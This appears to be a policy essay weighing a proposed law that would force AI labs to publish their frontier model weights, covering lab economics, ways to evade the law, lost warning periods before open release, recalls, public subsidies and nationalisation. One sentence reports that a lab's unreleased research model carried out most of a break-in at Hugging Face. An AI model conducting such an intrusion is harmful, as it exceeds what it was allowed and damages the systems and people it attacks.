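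Gold thinks any rule other than required open release would end in regulatory capture, because the leading labs have most of the knowledge needed to write rules on evaluators, computing thresholds or antitrust waivers, and every incident would add a requirement that only big companies could afford. A plain duty to publish, he wrote, has "nothing in it to game or dodge". He doesn't explain how it would slow development, but he calls it a real sacrifice for Anthropic, which would give up the profit from leading. His proposed law therefore relies on the mechanism Dean Ball described in July, in which free models cut the returns that pay for the next frontier model. Ball meant this as a criticism of open models, but Gold wants it to happen.

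Most advocates of open models want to speed AI up. Those who signed the July letter that Microsoft (2026) published support open weights because they want AI to spread into every sector of the economy.

### What a lab would do

The lab in the payback example spends $5 billion on a model and earns $0.2 billion a month once an equally capable free model appears. Under Gold's law, the free model is available from the first day, so the lab earns 12 × 0.2 = $2.4 billion over the year and loses $2.6 billion. A lab that expected this would spend at most $2.4 billion on its next model, 48% of what it had planned. If frontier computing would otherwise grow as fast as the scenario study assumes, a cut of that size puts the lab nearly ten months behind schedule. It can then return to its old pace if its income keeps growing.

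But a lab can publish its weights and still earn income from them. Anthropic could publish Fable under a licence like Moonshot's or Meta's and charge Amazon for every token it served. If that kept the example lab's gross profit at $0.5 billion a month, the lab would make $1 billion over the year and have little reason to cut its budget. Gold asked for open weights and didn't mention licences, so his law as written allows this.

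A lab could sell the work its model does, such as writing custom software or reviewing contracts, without giving customers direct access to the model. If the law counts this as offering the model to the public, it also covers an email service that filters spam with an unpublished model. If it doesn't, the law misses a large part of what AI companies could sell. Private contracts raise the same problem, since Anthropic first offered Mythos Preview only to organisations it had chosen. The leading labs would lobby over where to draw the line, so the law is more vulnerable to capture than Gold thinks.

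Finally, a lab could comply fully with the law by publishing last year's model and using this year's only for its own research. This would be very expensive for Anthropic, which earns most of its revenue from its newest models, whereas Google can pay for research with advertising revenue. The law would therefore hurt the two labs that depend on selling models much more than the older technology companies, an odd result for a law against entrenched power.

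A lab could also simply break the law and pay the fine. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, work out when that pays. In their model a developer can open its model as far as the law demands, stay closed and pay a penalty, or withdraw from the market. It opens up only if the penalty is at least

θ × [(δ − ε − c) × α₁ + α₀]

Here θ is the openness the law demands, from 0 to 1. The model's performance is α₀ when the developer finishes it and α₁ after a customer has adapted it, and revenue equals α₁. A developer that stays closed keeps a share δ of the revenue. One that opens up gains ε in reputation for each unit of performance and saves c in hosting costs. Suppose θ and δ are both 0.5, ε is 0.15, c is 0.01, and the customer adds nothing, so that α₀ and α₁ are both 1. The penalty then has to reach 0.67, or two-thirds of the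 revenue, for the developer to comply. A model five times as capable requires a penalty five times as large. A fixed fine would therefore lead developers to open their weaker models, while the leaders would pay it and stay closed.

If the standard and the penalty are both too high, the developer withdraws and nobody benefits. In reality, a lab that stopped selling a model could still use it for research.

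A duty to publish could also slow the use of AI rather than development at the frontier. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* describes an established developer that may charge a low fee at first so that a customer builds skill with its model and stays. Full openness can make a rival's model so easy to adopt that the developer gives up on keeping the customer and charges more while it can. The customer then does less to adapt the model to its own work. This effect can disappear if customers can transfer their skills to another model.

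### More time, less warning

Suppose that, without the law, a closed lab would launch a model with a dangerous hacking ability in January 2028, and an open-weight developer would match it four months later. The table shows when people would get the ability under the law, if labs obeyed it and sold nothing they hadn't published.

| Case | Paying customers get it | Anyone can download it | Warning for defenders |
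|---|---|---|---|
| No law | January 2028 | May 2028 | 4 months |
| Law slows the frontier by ten months | November 2028 | November 2028 | None |
| Law slows the frontier by three months | April 2028 | April 2028 | None |

Attackers get the ability later only if the law slows the frontier by more than the lag. With a four-month lag, a ten-month slowdown delays them by six months, but a three-month slowdown gives them the ability a month sooner. In both cases, defenders lose the period in which only the lab and its customers have the model.

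Some people friendly to open models value that period highly. Lambert agrees with Ball that open models reduce frontier investment, and he welcomes the slowdown because it gives society more time to deal with new capabilities. But he also thinks it is much safer for the best models to stay behind a controlled service for several months before similar open ones appear. Scott Alexander, who is neutral on open weights, makes a similar point in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. If the closed labs learn to align their models, he expects their lead of about six months to give them time to warn people and prepare. Gold's law would bring the slowdown Lambert welcomes, but it would also remove the months of controlled access that he thinks make release safer.

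The time labs have for security work before open models catch up is already shrinking, so losing it would do a little less harm. The newsletter post *Moonshot's Red Queen* argues that a lab could justify restricting a model for two months of security work when open models were at least six months behind, but that this justification no longer clearly holds after Kimi K3.

The law would also rule out recalls. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer to be sure of complying with June's order, which applied only to foreign nationals. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Whether or not the order was sensible, it would have been useless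 if Fable's weights had been public since launch.

The law would also make monitoring less effective. Stout argues that the company running an API is best placed to spot abuse, because it sees new accounts, payments, disguised connections and patterns of requests long before a regulator could. A lab could still watch its own customers, but anyone who wanted to avoid detection would use another host.

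None of this matters much for a model that does harm inside a lab. The research model that did most of July's break-in at Hugging Face was never on sale, so Gold's law would not have covered it. The law could affect such models only by shrinking the lab's budget, which also pays for safety staff and monitoring.

Narrower duties to publish would preserve the warning period. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* would give labs antitrust protection to cooperate on security if they publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent evaluators have tested them. *Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) would make large labs publish small "analog" models, distilled from their biggest ones and trained in a similar way, for outsiders to study. Neither proposal aims to slow AI, and neither would slow it much, because the labs would keep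 selling their best models at a premium.

### Paying for free models to slow paid ones

A government could get some of the same effect by subsidising free models instead of forcing developers to publish theirs. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, in the July argument with Ball, remarked that people who want a slowdown should consider this kind of state support. The subsidised model wouldn't have to be the best. In the payback example, the lab's profit falls from $5.8 billion to $0.2 billion if a free model of equal quality arrives after four months instead of twelve. Matching last year's frontier is cheap, but a model that far behind leaves the lab's profit intact. The subsidy would have to buy a much shorter lag, which Chinese developers already provide for free.

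Public spending on open models is small so far. The National Science Foundation and Nvidia pledged $152 million over five years for Ai2 to build open models for science, about half of it from the government, according to Jon Peddie Research. That is about $30 million a year, or 2% of the estimated $1.5 billion cost of one frontier training run in 2026. *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a non-profit backed by France, Google DeepMind and Salesforce has commitments of $400 million. The Department of Energy is producing open-weight science models, the first with the American start-up Arcee (Department of Energy, 2026).

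These sponsors want faster progress. The department expects its models to accelerate scientific discovery, and a politician who voted for the money to slow AI down would find that vote hard to justify. But the funding could still slow the frontier as a side effect. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) argues that open AI won't widen access as open-source software did unless public institutions step in, partly because data on how people use open models stays scattered among the many companies that run them. If that's right, free models need public money just to remain good competitors.

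*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* also considers a government subsidy that covers part of what customers pay to use a model. A small subsidy can leave everyone better off, but it can also lead the established developer to raise its fee by more than the subsidy and become less open. A government that wanted to slow AI development through subsidies would therefore have to pay for training free models, because subsidizing customers could raise the leading lab's income.

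### Who would pay for the frontier

If the law worked, selling models would no longer pay for frontier training. Ball predicted that a world dominated by open weights would end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as "digital public infrastructure". Andrew Curran, who comments on AI online, predicted nationalised labs. These two outcomes could have very different effects on the speed of AI development. A government that provides AI the way it provides roads could reasonably settle for a cheap model from last year, while one that takes over a lab for military reasons wants the strongest model there is.

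Stout replied that neither has to follow. A public good is one that a person can use without leaving less for others, and whose supplier can't exclude people who don't pay. Published weights nearly fit this definition, and so does open-source software, which private companies and volunteers supply without the state. Companies that sell complementary products do pay for free models. Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China* reports that Nvidia has made big investments in three American companies that build open models: Reflection AI, Poolside and Thinking Machines. But it describes the rest of the American open-weight sector as small, and Chinese models as still better. Stout's examples show that private sponsors will pay for good models that trail the leading one. Under Gold's law they would have to pay for the leading model itself, which the scenario study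 estimates would cost $18 billion per training run by 2030.

Konwinski suggests a research commons that would give scientists from many institutions frontier-scale computing. The commons would need funding to match, and he wants it to compete at the frontier in the open, so it would replace the lost private investment and undo the slowdown.

Government budgets are large enough to pay for the model in the payback example. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes commitments to AI for science that would cover its cost. However, the money is for research awards, datasets and facilities across more than 15 agencies, so little of it may go to training models.

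Governments are also moving towards owning part of the industry, but not because free models have ruined it. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) argues that nationalisation usually starts with equity stakes, subsidies and procurement, and notes reports that OpenAI discussed giving the US government 5% of its shares. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock, and Trump said his team would "look into" public ownership, according to *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026). Both ideas assume that the labs will be very profitable. A government that held half of OpenAI's shares would lose a lot of money under Gold's law, so it would be less likely to pass such a law.

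Other people support public ownership because they see AI as dangerous or important. Ackerman, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that can't be left to oligarchs. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* quotes Sam Altman saying in March that building human-level AI "might be better" as a government project, though he thought this unlikely. Curran could therefore turn out to be right for reasons unrelated to free models.

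### What the proposal depends on

Gold's law would slow frontier AI development if labs fund it by selling access to their models, because losing those sales would lead to smaller training runs. That condition fits Anthropic and OpenAI reasonably well, Google less well, and a government not at all. The law would also have to cover finished products and private contracts, and stop labs from charging the companies that host their models. With those additions it might cause a delay of several months, but it would no longer be the simple rule that Gold wanted.

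The effect of an American open-release law also depends on how much Chinese labs rely on American ones. The law would give Moonshot the weights of every new American model on launch day, so Moonshot wouldn't need distillation. If Chinese progress mostly follows American discoveries, smaller American budgets would slow both countries. Lambert thinks K3 shows that Chinese labs can do more than follow. He also reports that Xi Jinping publicly committed China to open-source AI the week K3 launched. If Lambert is right about the labs, they could start from the American weights and take the lead, which is one reason an American government is unlikely to pass this law alone.

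The proposal fails completely if investors or governments keep paying for models that nobody outside the lab can use. The models on sale would then improve more slowly, while the strongest ones would keep improving in private and speed up the labs' own research. Outsiders would need someone inside the labs to tell them how fast this was happening. Gold would let governments see unreleased models, but he rejects laws requiring embedded evaluators because he thinks they lead to capture.
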